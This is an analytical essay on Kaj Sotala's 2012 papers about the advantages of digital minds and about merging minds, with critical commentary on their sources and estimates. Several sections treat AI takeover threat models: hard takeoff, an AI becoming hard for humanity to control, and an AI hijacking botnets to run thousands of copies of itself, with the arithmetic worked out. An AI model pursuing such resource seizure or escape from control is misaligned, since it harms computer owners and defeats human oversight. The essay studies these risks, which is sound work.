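# Kaj Sotala's 2012 papers on the advantages of digital minds and on merging minds

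## Where the two papers came from, 2009 to 2011

Kaj Sotala is a Finnish writer and researcher who works on the long-term consequences of artificial intelligence. In 2012 he published two papers in one issue of the International Journal of Machine Consciousness, on pages 275–291 and 293–312 (Sotala, *Academic Papers*). In the first, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveys the factors that might make a mind running on a computer more powerful than humans and sorts them into four groups. He wrote the second, *Coalescing Minds*, with Harri Valpola, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at Aalto University in Finland. Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue that artificial connections between brains could join two or more minds, with results ranging from improved communication to a full merger, and that this might loosen the borders of personal identity.

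A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer. It might be an upload, which is a hypothetical human mind moved into software (other authors write "whole brain emulation"), or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reach goals across a wide range of tasks and need not resemble a human. Sotala adopts a definition of intelligence as how well an agent achieves goals in many environments. Optimization power is broader. It is an agent's overall ability to get what it wants, and it includes money and allies as well as intelligence. An "advantage" is anything that may lead digital minds to gather more optimization power than humans, so the ability to copy oneself can be on Sotala's list even though it doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

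Recursive self-improvement happens when a mind changes itself in ways that make it better at making further changes. For instance, an AGI that improves its pattern recognition may notice inefficiencies in its own workings, and fixing those frees processing time for finding more. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains dominant power before humans have time to react. In the 2012 survey, Sotala worries about digital minds that end up with more optimization power than humanity and very different goals.

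### The Singularity Institute

Sotala cites Eliezer Yudkowsky for the ideas of optimization power, recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its mission as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes its main approach as research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky, described the institute less kindly in *Shulman On Superorgs*, as an organization dedicated to the proposition that a single powerful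 mind will soon rule the world.

Sotala's tie to the Singularity Institute was fairly loose in these years. His 2010 conference paper lists him as a visiting fellow, and the visiting fellows were volunteers, according to the call for applicants, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*. Blogging as xuenay about his stay in the institute's shared house, he described people "basically being free to do whatever they want" and admitted that he had found this a little hard to get used to (*Travel diary, days 38-47*). By 2012 he was a research associate, the title he gives on the survey next to his affiliation with the University of Helsinki; on the paper with Valpola he gives only the university. Associates drew no salary. The institute might pay for expenses such as conference travel, but it could not support them full time, according to the discussion under *The Singularity Institute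 is expanding its research program*. It hired Sotala as a research fellow only in late 2012. Both 2012 papers went through peer review at an outside journal, and neither was an institute publication.

### Hanson's copied workers

The earliest source for both papers is the essay *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). Hanson supposed that designing intelligence from scratch would prove extremely hard, and that people would first learn to model small units of the brain well enough to run a whole brain in software. They could do this without understanding how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can port a program to a new machine without understanding it. Anyone with the hardware could then make copies of the resulting worker, each already trained.

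Hanson gave the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who has no particular feelings about having copies around. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks it would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan. So she keeps making copies until the wage falls to her minimum. Even if only a few uploads reason this way, a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of one person.

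At this stage, wages can fall only as low as the least demanding upload will accept, which may be well above the cost of the hardware. Hanson argued that selection would bring wages most of the way down to that cost. Uploads who value life even when it is hard will copy themselves more, and lenders will seek them out, so after enough rounds of copying their values will dominate. He expected uploads to give up "frills" but not to become as poor as possible, since lineages that copied wildly would eventually lose out to lineages that invested well. By 2008, as Sotala reports, Hanson was arguing that copying would drive wages down to machine-subsistence levels, the bare cost of running the worker. Total wealth would still rise, and Hanson thought ordinary people with diversified assets could grow richer even as their wages collapsed.

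### The mailing-list post of February 2009

Every upload in Hanson's scenario remains a separate person. He mentioned merging copies only in passing, as one of the developments that would end the era he was describing and make it hard to see further. Sotala took up the subject roughly where Hanson left off. On 16 February 2009 he posted to extropy-chat, a transhumanist mailing list, a passage translated from the draft of a book he was writing in Finnish. In the post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (Sotala 2009), he asked whether a society of uploads would remain a society of individuals in the long term, and argued that it would not.

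His argument starts from distributed cognition, a line of research that treats groups of people as information-processing systems. His example is an airline cockpit, where flight control gives the captain a new altitude and the other pilots, listening in, begin to adjust before the captain has finished the exchange. If the captain misses a word, the co-pilot can supply it, because a second part of the system has stored the same message. Researchers in this field had also proposed that a social organization is a kind of cognitive architecture, since it largely determines how information flows through the group.

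If societies process information, Sotala continued, then the most competitive ones are those that process it fastest and most efficiently. Brains process information well partly because their parts evolved to share it at high bandwidth. Uploads under competitive pressure therefore have reason to share information in the same way. Because they are software, they could build connections that pass knowledge directly from one mind to another, as between regions of a single brain. With enough bandwidth, the uploads would lose some of their individuality and meld into "hive minds". Ordinary computer programs might meld into them too.

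He expected linking minds to take time. Each mind might need its own custom connection, and joining requires trust because linked systems can do each other a lot of damage, as computer viruses show. Families of copies have a head start because a method that works for two of them soon works for all, and they can trust one another as much as they trust themselves. If linking makes work more efficient, the linked families will outcompete whoever stays separate and dominate the economy.

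The argument is weak where it moves from "societies process information" to "more bandwidth wins". A good cockpit crew works as a unit through training and overheard speech, while each pilot keeps a separate mind. The example shows that groups can think together, but it doesn't show whether merging would improve on that. Copies also have the least to tell each other. Hanson had already remarked that a large family of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity, because its members think alike. Sotala's post does not address this, though it describes creativity as drawing on a shared pool of ideas. He still made the competitive argument when he summarized *Coalescing Minds* on his blog the year after it appeared, writing that individual minds might be outcompeted and that power might accumulate to group minds.

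### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman, also a visiting fellow of the institute, reached a related conclusion in a different way. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Their minds stay separate, but they are united in that none objects to being deleted as long as the others carry on.

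Shulman argued that this willingness would be worth a lot of money. Human productivity varies with fatigue and boredom, so an employer could save an emulation at its sharpest, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. He guessed that this might multiply output severalfold for jobs of under an hour. Larger gains could come from trying different kinds of schooling or simulated brain surgery on thousands or millions of copies, keeping the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Regular deletion would also keep loyalties from drifting, since no copy would live long enough to change its mind. An emulation that minded being deleted would refuse all of this. In a market like Hanson's, where wages barely cover the rent on the hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms push wages below what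 such individuals need to keep running.

It is less obvious that anyone would volunteer. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an identical copy is built elsewhere. He conceded that the survey question concerned a person's successors, whereas members of a superorganism would have to be willing to die for their siblings. But he thought any source of that willingness would do, whether a soldier's patriotism or a theory of personal identity, and that only a few suitable people would need to become the first emulations. Superorganisms, in his view, could staff an incorruptible police force or a permanent tyranny, and they would tend to predominate unless a global authority could control the competition.

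Sotala's post came eleven months before the date on the event notice for Shulman's talk at Oxford, the Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), which is dated 27 January 2010. Both men start from Hanson and argue that trust gives families of copies an advantage. This similarity doesn't show that one influenced the other, and Sotala's 2010 conference paper cites Hanson but not Shulman. Shulman's documented influence is in the 2012 survey, where Sotala relies on him for several points. Sotala also connects their ideas there, suggesting that a light form of mind coalescence might strengthen the unity of a superorganism.

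### The conference paper of 2010

At the 2009 European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona, Sotala spoke about three things that mislead people about the safety of AGI, including "anthropomorphic trust". The 2012 survey is an extended version of *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala 2010), a short paper for the next year's conference in Munich. In that paper, Sotala asked how an AI might become dangerous and grouped the possible answers under hardware, self-improvement and architecture, other advantages from software, and human handicaps.

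In the hardware part of the paper, Sotala compared two estimates of computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had estimated that a biologically detailed emulation of a brain would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations per second, which a million dollars would buy at some point between 2019 and 2044. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of what the brain itself computes was far lower, about 10¹¹ operations per second. If researchers ran and studied emulations and worked out how to do the same thinking with leaner algorithms, their machines would have far more computing power than they needed, which the 2012 survey calls a hardware overhang. Sotala wrote that an AI on such a machine might think twenty-five years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds. Twenty-five years is roughly 7.9 × 10⁸ seconds, so the speed-up is about 10⁸. He gives no derivation, but dividing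 Sandberg and Bostrom's range by Moravec's figure gives a speed-up between 10⁷ and 10¹⁴, so 10⁸ is near the cautious end.

All of this assumes that surplus computing power turns into speed. Sotala knew that it might not, because computers were gaining power mostly by adding processors that work in parallel, which doesn't speed up a task whose steps must follow one another. He answered that the brain is itself massively parallel, so general intelligence must parallelize well. I would not rely on that argument. The brain shows that many slow units together can think at human speed, but not that more units would make the same train of thought run a hundred million times faster. By 2012 he claimed only that extra parallel power might act more like a bigger working memory, and the survey does not mention the eight seconds.

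Sotala wrote in his discussion of self-improvement that an AI might avoid the reasoning errors psychologists have catalogued in humans, or learn to exploit them. It might also have thoughts no human can have, such as an intuitive grasp of spaces with 10,000 dimensions. He was cautious about the pace of improvement, writing that the first AIs might have worse flaws than humans and need a lot of work, and that a chain of self-improvements "might or might not 'go critical'".

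The third category is closest to the 2009 post. Following Hanson, Sotala noted that copyable workers could take over much of the economy. He added that an AI's copies might exchange information constantly, more as parts of a brain do than as people do. An AI pitted against humanity would therefore be better compared to "an entire society of agents working in perfect coordination" than to a lone genius. The size of that society would depend on the hardware it could buy or steal. For scale, Sotala cited botnets (networks of hijacked computers) of up to 350,000 machines, and Folding@home, a volunteer computing project whose 290,000 active clients together reached about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A network like Folding@home could run about ten thousand minds of Moravec's size, but not even one of Sandberg and Bostrom's emulations. Much of the threat in this category thus depends on the same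 uncertain estimate as the eight-second figure.

He singled out one human handicap, which is that people understand other minds by treating them as human, even when explicitly told not to. An AI would probably be just as bad at understanding people at first, but it could build itself a module for understanding them.

Sotala concluded from this that an AI could become "close to impossible for humanity to effectively control", and that it could be a threat without being hostile, because it might need resources that humans also need. The paper supports this only as a possibility, since it gives dates for the hardware but doesn't estimate how likely the other advantages are or how soon they would arrive.

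The longer version began as a collaboration with Zack M. Davis, who withdrew. Sotala then posted a draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, on the forum LessWrong, with "other advantages from software" now recast as "co-operative advantages". One reader found it "kind of lacking in meat", and others sent suggestions. Several of these correspond to passages in the published survey, including references to the philosopher David Chalmers, which Sotala immediately promised to add, and a new sense for perceiving computer code. A reader also proposed that uploads might cure their lack of motivation by stimulating their own reward systems. The published version describes this practice, known as wireheading, as a danger.

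## The 2012 paper on the advantages of digital minds

In the journal version, Sotala sorts the advantages of digital minds into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. He explains how each advantage would work and cites what evidence he can find, mostly from computer science and psychology because nobody had a digital mind to study. He doesn't estimate how likely any of the advantages is.

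### Hardware

Sotala starts from a baseline, the least hardware that would give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain. Any hardware beyond that counts as an advantage, since people can upgrade a computer but can do little to upgrade a brain. Nobody knew how much hardware the baseline required. Besides the two estimates he had used in 2010, Sotala cites an older one by Bostrom of 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the AI researcher John Storrs Hall's view that an ordinary computer of the day might be enough.

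If the extra power is serial, meaning that each step of a computation finishes sooner, the mind thinks faster. A mind that runs 10 percent faster gains 36.5 days of thinking time a year, and Sotala expects it to outcompete any rival with equal skills and resources. Faster minds could also design faster computers. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of research, measured in the researchers' subjective time. Digital researchers who move onto each new machine would need two calendar years for the first doubling, then one year, then six months, and the whole series would fit within four years. Sotala expects something, such as the time it takes to build the computers, to interrupt this "speed explosion".

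When the extra power comes from parallel processors instead, Amdahl's law gives the benefit. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose 95 percent of a mind's work can run in parallel and the mind gets 1,000 processors instead of one. The speedup is 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20 times. A million processors would hardly improve on that, because the remaining 5 percent of the work takes as long as before.

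Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, answered this with results from Sandia National Laboratories, where he and his colleagues ran three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial part made up 0.4 to 0.8 percent of each program, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021. He attributed the difference to people running bigger problems on bigger machines, with a finer grid or more time steps, where nearly all the added work is parallel. If the serial part takes up a share s of the running time on the parallel machine, the speedup becomes s + (1 − s)n, which is about 950 for s = 0.05 and n = 1,000. The two formulas are compatible because Amdahl's gives the time saved on a fixed job, while Gustafson's gives the extra work that fits into a fixed time.

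A reader of the 2011 draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, could not follow this passage, and Sotala promised to clarify it. In the final text he explains that the larger working memory would let a mind pursue more trains of thought at once and weigh more things in a decision. His evidence is that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This is thin support, because a larger brain comes with wiring that grew along with it, whereas a mind with more processors still needs algorithms that can use them. Sotala partly concedes this later, when he lists parallel power among the advantages that depend on how easily minds can be modified.

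### Self-improvement

A mind with access to its own source code can change how it thinks, if it understands itself well enough to know which changes are sensible. The designers of an AGI can build it with this in mind and let it read its own design documents. An upload inherits a brain that nobody designed and that neuroscientists may not yet understand. Either kind of mind could also try changes on thousands of copies of itself, as Shulman had proposed, and keep only those that survive long testing.

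The simplest improvement is a better algorithm. An AGI might find a published paper with a faster version of some method it uses and swap it in. To show how much such changes can matter, Sotala cites *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

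The figures come from Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert, and the council offered them as "just one example". It added that progress in speech recognition, translation or chess is hard to express as a number because much of it is in the quality of the results. Human researchers needed fifteen years to find these improvements. The example shows that a working algorithm can be very far from the best one, but not that a mind's algorithms could be improved as much or that the mind would find the improvements quickly.

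Sotala next discusses designing new mental modules. He takes the term from evolutionary psychology, where a module is a part of a mind that specializes in one kind of information, such as faces or language. Specialized modules do better than general-purpose methods because they exploit regularities in their problem, whereas a fully general learner faces an unlimited number of possible solutions. A mind that could build new modules as needed might therefore outperform humans in any field, even on hardware no better than a brain. Improving a module that designs other modules would help most.

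Some biologists had objected that animals use general rules of learning. Sotala answers, following the psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, that even a rule of formal logic works only on a restricted kind of input, namely if-then statements. This meets the objection, but if a rule of logic counts as a module, so does almost any algorithm. The claim that better modules would help a mind is then easy to accept, but we learn little from it about how hard they are to design.

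His most concrete example is the sense for computer code, which was Yudkowsky's idea. A sense such as vision picks out what stays the same while the raw input changes, which is why a blue object still looks blue under yellow light. Programmers have no comparable sense for software, and any diagram of a program shows only a small part of it. A "codic cortex" would let a mind perceive that a recursive program for the Fibonacci numbers does the same thing as one that uses a loop. A reader of the draft had suggested that an upload might acquire this sense by having the bits of a program fed into simulated neurons, which would then adapt. Sotala left that suggestion out and called the whole idea of new senses speculative.

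A digital mind might also edit its motivation. Humans procrastinate and burn out, and a mind that did neither would have a clear advantage. An upload could run fresh copies, as in Shulman's scheme, or remove the neural effects of fatigue. The designers of an AGI might never build in boredom.

A mind that can modify itself can also deceive itself. Sotala uses "wireheading" for any self-modification that makes a mind's goals seem achieved when they are not. His example is an upload that can't bear the thought of its friends dying and so gives itself the delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it may not want the delusion removed. A mind that avoids wireheading may still change its motives in a way that makes it worse at pursuing its original goals. Sotala suggests that it could try to prove in advance that a change leaves its goals intact, or test the change on copies of itself. Either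 precaution would make a careful mind improve itself more slowly than a reckless one.

### Co-operation

Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over eighteen years. Most people need two or three decades before they do productive work. A digital mind can make a trained adult copy of itself for the price of access to hardware.

Sotala estimates that a mind that hijacked other people's computers could run 12,000 copies of itself. He gives the inputs but not the arithmetic, which is as follows. Folding@home performed 10¹⁵ operations per second on 290,000 computers, or 3.4 × 10⁹ per computer. Sotala assumes that future personal computers will be a hundred times faster, so each would perform 3.4 × 10¹¹. A hijacked network of 350,000 such computers would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If one mind needs 10¹³, the network could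 run about 12,000 copies.

He calls this "relatively conservative" because it assumes the mind would be no better at breaking into computers than the best human criminals. But 350,000 machines is the top of the range he cites for the size of such networks, and another study found that they rarely exceed a few thousand. A network of 3,000 machines would run about a hundred copies. The estimate also depends on the figure of 10¹³ per mind, which lies between Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's. With 350,000 machines, the network could run 1.2 million copies at 10¹¹ per mind, but only 1,200 at 10¹⁴. At 10¹⁸, the low end for an upload, it would run a single mind at about an eighth of human speed.

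The calculation also leaves out the delays caused by splitting a mind across machines. If each machine performs 3.4 × 10¹¹ operations per second, a copy needs about 29 of them, all belonging to other people and connected only through the internet. Folding@home can work this way because its volunteers' computers process separate pieces of a problem, but a mind's parts presumably have to exchange information constantly. *Designing a Digital Future* warns that, for problems that don't break into independent pieces, communication can take up so much of the running time that processor speed becomes "largely irrelevant". Builders of supercomputers pay for special internal networks for this reason. The difficulty would disappear if personal computers became about 3,000 times faster than in 2012, since one machine could then run a whole mind. On Sotala's own assumption of a hundredfold gain, 12,000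 is better read as an upper limit.

Having many copies helps only if they work together. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed why large groups of selfish people struggle to achieve what all of them want. When everyone enjoys a benefit whether or not they contributed, each person does better by leaving the work to others. Designers could avoid this by building minds that have no self-interest and share the same goals, so that losing any one copy would hardly matter to the rest. Uploads might achieve this by forming one of Shulman's superorganisms or by joining their minds directly. Sotala accepts that copying alone would not be enough, since copies of a selfish person would also be selfish. He says that for uploads who co-operate no better than humans do, copyability might even be a disadvantage, because it would drive down their wages without letting them pool their wealth.

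He also expects digital minds to understand one another better. People misunderstand each other partly because they attach somewhat different concepts to the same word. Copies of a mind would start with nearly identical concepts. Other minds could use a module that simulates how different listeners might interpret a message and adds caveats to rule out the wrong readings. Digital minds could also send far more information at once than speech or writing can carry.

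Skills might become transferable in the same way. If a mind can isolate a skill as a self-contained module, it can share the module with any other mind that wants it. In the extreme case, a whole population might rely on a few shared modules and learn very little individually. How far this could go depends on whether skills can be separated from the rest of a mind. Sotala makes the point conditional and offers no evidence that they can. Copying a whole mind avoids this problem, but it creates another mind that has the skill instead of adding the skill to an existing one.

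### Human handicaps

The last group consists of human weaknesses that a digital mind might not share. Some biases come from mental shortcuts. For example, someone asked to predict a company's growth over the next five years may instead judge how fast it has grown so far and use that as the forecast. A digital mind might edit the shortcut or stop itself from accepting the answer unchecked. Sotala notes that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that some errors come from limited computing capacity and that more hardware might reduce them. But a digital mind would also have finite resources and would need shortcuts of its own, which might fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

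Sotala also returns to people's habit of treating other minds as human, and adds that even a mild difference between minds can mislead them. Someone who is calm, for example, tends to overestimate how much self-control they will have when angry or aroused. He thinks humans may be at a lasting disadvantage if self-modification is easy, because the minds they were learning to predict would keep changing.

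Other biases may have evolved because they were socially useful. A person who sincerely overrates their chances of success may find it easier to win allies, and people often construct respectable reasons for emotional reactions. If these tendencies are strong, Sotala writes, a mind without them could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories. This is a large claim to base on a proposal about human evolution. Scientists already have ways of working around their biases, and a mind without those biases would still have to wait for experiments.

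For this part, one reader of the draft asked for examples of strange solutions that computers had found to problems, and made a suggestion about chips designed for one particular algorithm. The published version includes neither. Another reader thought the draft's treatment of improved uploads was very unimaginative, and the final text is still restrained on that subject.

### Hardware growth and overhang

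Sotala then says that how quickly digital minds could use their advantages depends largely on how hardware grows and how easily minds can be modified. Speed and copying depend directly on hardware, and better hardware would also help with communication, new modules and overcoming bias. Faster hardware improvement would therefore make the takeoff steeper.

The timing matters as well as the rate, because a hardware overhang also arises if programmers take longer to learn how to build a mind than engineers take to build a powerful enough computer. Sotala cites a talk that Shulman and Sandberg gave at the 2010 conference in Munich. Sandberg summarized the argument the next day in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware limits AI, the first human-level AI will appear on the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have little capacity left for more copies, and the supply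 of new computers will at first limit growth. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving until the breakthrough, which can then lead to a sudden explosion. Late AI is therefore more dangerous than early AI, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

Figures elsewhere in Sotala's paper suggest an overhang, though he doesn't combine them. If trends held, a computer able to run an upload would cost a million dollars by 2044 at the latest. In an informal survey at a 2011 conference, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. An AGI would probably need less computing power than an upload, which widens the gap between the two dates.

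Shulman and Sandberg's reason for expecting slow software is also a reason to doubt rapid self-improvement. Sandberg wrote that progress in AI depends on rare insights and slow experiments, and that 10,000 people probably can't achieve more in one year than 1,000 people can in ten. If so, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would face the same limit. Greater serial speed would help them more, except where they had to wait for results from the physical world. An overhang could therefore suddenly produce a huge digital workforce without making it much more intelligent as quickly.

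Sotala adds that a halt in hardware progress would not keep anyone safe permanently. The physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second, 10¹⁵ times the highest estimate for an upload. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but given this physical limit, the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the maximum.

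### How easily minds can be modified

Better modules, shared skills, freedom from bias and perfect co-operation all depend to some degree on minds being easy to understand and change. Sotala's main source for doubting that they will be is the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who argued in 2007 that a mind may be a complex system in the technical sense, meaning that its overall behavior can't be derived from the rules its parts follow. If so, a mind could not tell from reading its own code which edits would make it more intelligent.

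Sotala replies that such a mind could still improve by systematically trying out related designs, only more slowly. This fits Loosemore's position. He wanted AI researchers to experiment more because they could not calculate the answer, and he expected experiments to produce results quickly. In a later essay with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, he called the idea of machines designing ever better machines "quite plausible". His objection therefore mostly affects how a mind would improve itself. If he is right, it could not prove in advance that a change is safe, so testing on copies would be the main safeguard.

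A related worry is whether general intelligence has a compact theory, like relativity, or is more of a "swiss army knife" of separate tricks. If it is a swiss army knife, Sotala says, improving a mind might be difficult and slow. But his section on modules argues that specialized parts make minds effective, and the stronger that argument is, the more a mind resembles the swiss army knife. He could answer that separate tools are easier to replace one at a time, but he doesn't discuss it.

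Even if minds are very hard to modify, digital minds would still have the advantages of serial speed and copying. Hanson's uploads need only these, since their makers copy brains they don't understand. Shulman's superorganisms need little more, because their founders can pick people who are already willing to be deleted. Doubts about modification therefore weaken the claims about self-improvement most, and much of the economic argument still holds.

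### Organizations as superhuman agents

In the proceedings of the Munich conference, Bach had argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. He thought AGI would add to their power, but that the change would only be quantitative.

Sotala answers that organizations share only some of the advantages on his list. Hiring more people gives them parallel power but no serial speed. Peer review helps them counter bias, but groupthink gives them new biases. They can't design new mental modules or gain any of the co-operative advantages. Above all, they become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups inside them can take them over for other purposes.

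This is a good reply about organizations made up of humans, but Bach's claim was about what happens when organizations acquire AGI. Sotala notes that an AGI owned by a company could accumulate property for its owner. A company staffed by fast, copyable minds would have most of the advantages on his list. It would differ from existing companies in more than size, which counts against Bach, but it would still be a company with owners. Sotala's comparison doesn't settle whether the owners could keep control of it.

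### Slow development

At the end of the paper, Sotala suggests that hard takeoff may have received "a disproportionate amount of attention". He accepts that it is prudent to plan for an AI that becomes superintelligent within hours or weeks, because that leaves the least time to react. But he thinks arguments over whether this is plausible distract from the danger of digital minds that develop over years or decades. A long quiet period would be poor evidence of safety, since digital minds might stay fairly weak for a long time until a breakthrough in hardware or software made them much stronger, or several coalitions might hold one another in check until the balance of power shifted.

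Sotala's tone had changed since 2010, when he argued from a similar list of advantages that humanity might find an AI almost impossible to control. In the closing passage of the 2012 paper, he calls it "an open question" how far digital minds could realize their advantages, though he still describes the fast scenario as a real possibility. He later wrote in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that AI systems might still plausibly become dominant within days or weeks.

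## The 2012 paper on merging minds

In the survey of digital minds' advantages, joining minds is only one of several ways uploads might come to co-operate. *Coalescing Minds* examines how minds could be joined, starting from living brains.

Mind coalescence means joining two or more minds through direct connections, so that each can use what the others know without having to learn it. In a light coalescence, the minds exchange information now and then and otherwise stay separate. In a full one, each mind can consciously recall whatever the others can, and they may end up with a single stream of conscious thought. Sotala and Valpola count copying memories as a special case, in which the receiving mind keeps its own way of thinking.

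Their main example is an economist who merges with a physicist. Suppose a phenomenon in economics is related to one in physics, but only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other, but that would take a long time, and they would first have to suspect that it was worth doing. After merging, the economist could draw on the physicist's knowledge without first knowing that it was useful. This is a better case for merging than the 2009 post made, because an economist and a physicist have more to tell each other than copies of one person do. Still, people trained in two fields often miss connections between them, so a shared memory makes the discovery possible but not necessarily quick.

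Minds might also merge to be sure of each other's loyalty, since an ally who has become part of you can't betray you. A mind might merge with a copy of itself to attend to several things at once. Humans are bad at this. For example, someone looking for a free seat in a cinema can miss friends waving at them. Other motives are more personal, such as wanting to know what it is like to have a strong visual imagination.

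### Three ways to join minds

The simplest way to merge two minds is to connect their brains the way the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibers, connects the two hemispheres of one brain. Surgeons sometimes cut this band to treat severe epilepsy, and each hemisphere then seems to have its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola expect linking two brains to do the opposite and produce one mind with one focus of attention. Cutting the link later would leave two minds again, and neither could access the other's knowledge.

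Sotala and Valpola prefer to connect people through exocortices, hypothetical implants that would work as added parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In a living brain, two conscious trains of thought would interfere with each other, partly because active neurons inhibit their neighbors. An exocortex could keep the trains of thought apart while letting them all change the same connection strengths, where a brain-like system stores memories. Each train of thought could then use what the others had learned. With a standard interface, even strangers could link up immediately, much as people who share a language can talk when they first meet.

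The remaining option is to upload people first. If one computer runs the brains of two people, Albert and Bob, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's may be no different from connecting two of Albert's, and merging becomes a software problem. But the uploading methods that look most viable require slicing up the original brain, and Sotala and Valpola suspect that exocortices will arrive sooner.

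The exocortex is somewhat less appealing than it first appears. The living cortex can hold only one conscious train of thought, so having several works best once the exocortex has completely taken over the cortex's functions, and by then the person is mostly an upload. Until then, linked exocortices would mainly let people send each other images, tastes and ideas very quickly.

### What an exocortex requires of the brain

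Sotala and Valpola assume that nearly all of the cortex runs variations of one algorithm, so engineers would not have to work out hundreds of different ones. Their best evidence comes from young animals in which surgeons replaced the fibers carrying sound with fibers from the eyes. The area that normally processes sound developed visual representations instead. Mice born with an extra gene for a light-sensitive pigment learn to see colors that other mice can't. Some of this flexibility lasts into adulthood, since people who receive visual information as touch on the tongue eventually experience it as seeing.

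These results show that the cortex can adapt to unfamiliar input. They are weaker evidence that it could adapt to an implant, because the surgery and the gene affected brains that were still developing, while most people who want an exocortex would be adults. Sotala and Valpola concede that adults have lost much of this plasticity. An adult with damage to the area for color vision stays color-blind, whereas a small child would probably recover. Engineers would also have to identify the common algorithm, if there is one.

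The second assumption concerns attention. According to a model called biased competition, each area of the cortex represents its own input, and when the input is ambiguous, signals from other areas favor one interpretation. For instance, if a dark shape could be a dog or a bag, the sound of barking favors the dog. The winning interpretation influences further areas in turn, until most of the cortex represents the same object. A stimulus too weak to influence neighboring areas stays subliminal, and only one that activates the whole cortex enters long-term memory. An exocortex could take part in this process if it followed the same rules and had enough connections with the cortex for each to influence which interpretation wins in the other. The two would first have to learn what each other's signals mean, which would take at least days and more likely months or years.

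Computer simulations of this model reproduce many features of attention. But the model poses a problem for the plan to run several streams of thought at once. If strong connections pull two systems toward the same object, strongly linked exocortices should also end up with a single focus. Designers would have to block competition between streams while preserving it within each one. Sotala and Valpola leave open what it would take for one mind to have several conscious thought processes.

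They also assume that the cortex can move memories around. New memories form in the hippocampus and gradually settle in the cortex without the person noticing. Some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the sleeping half can't remember what happened until both halves have been awake together. People who lose cortex slowly can compensate with what is left. An exocortex might therefore absorb a person's mind as the brain aged, although something would have to replace the regions outside the cortex too. But in all these cases the memories stay within one brain and travel along pathways that evolved for the purpose. Someone who compensates for lost tissue may also have relearned a skill rather than moved the memory of it.

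### From 96 electrodes to millions

The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibers. Sotala and Valpola think the number of connections in a link between minds should be of a similar order of magnitude, "probably at least millions". They cite an array of 96 electrodes that let a person control a robotic hand by thought. A million connections is about 10,000 times as many, and 200 million is about two million times as many. They still describe the question as "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques".

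Electrode counts have grown slowly. A table of human implants as of June 2026 in Live in the Future lists 1,024 electrodes for Neuralink's device and 421 for Paradromics's. Precision Neuroscience reached 4,096 in 2024, a record according to PC Gamer, but with a temporary device that lies on the surface of the brain. A newer chip developed at Columbia Engineering has 65,536 electrodes and can record from up to 1,024 at a time. Columbia Engineering reported in December 2025 that short recordings in patients during surgery were under way. The 96-electrode experiment dates from 2006, so the number of electrodes in long-term implants has grown about tenfold in twenty years. At that rate, reaching a million would take roughly another sixty years.

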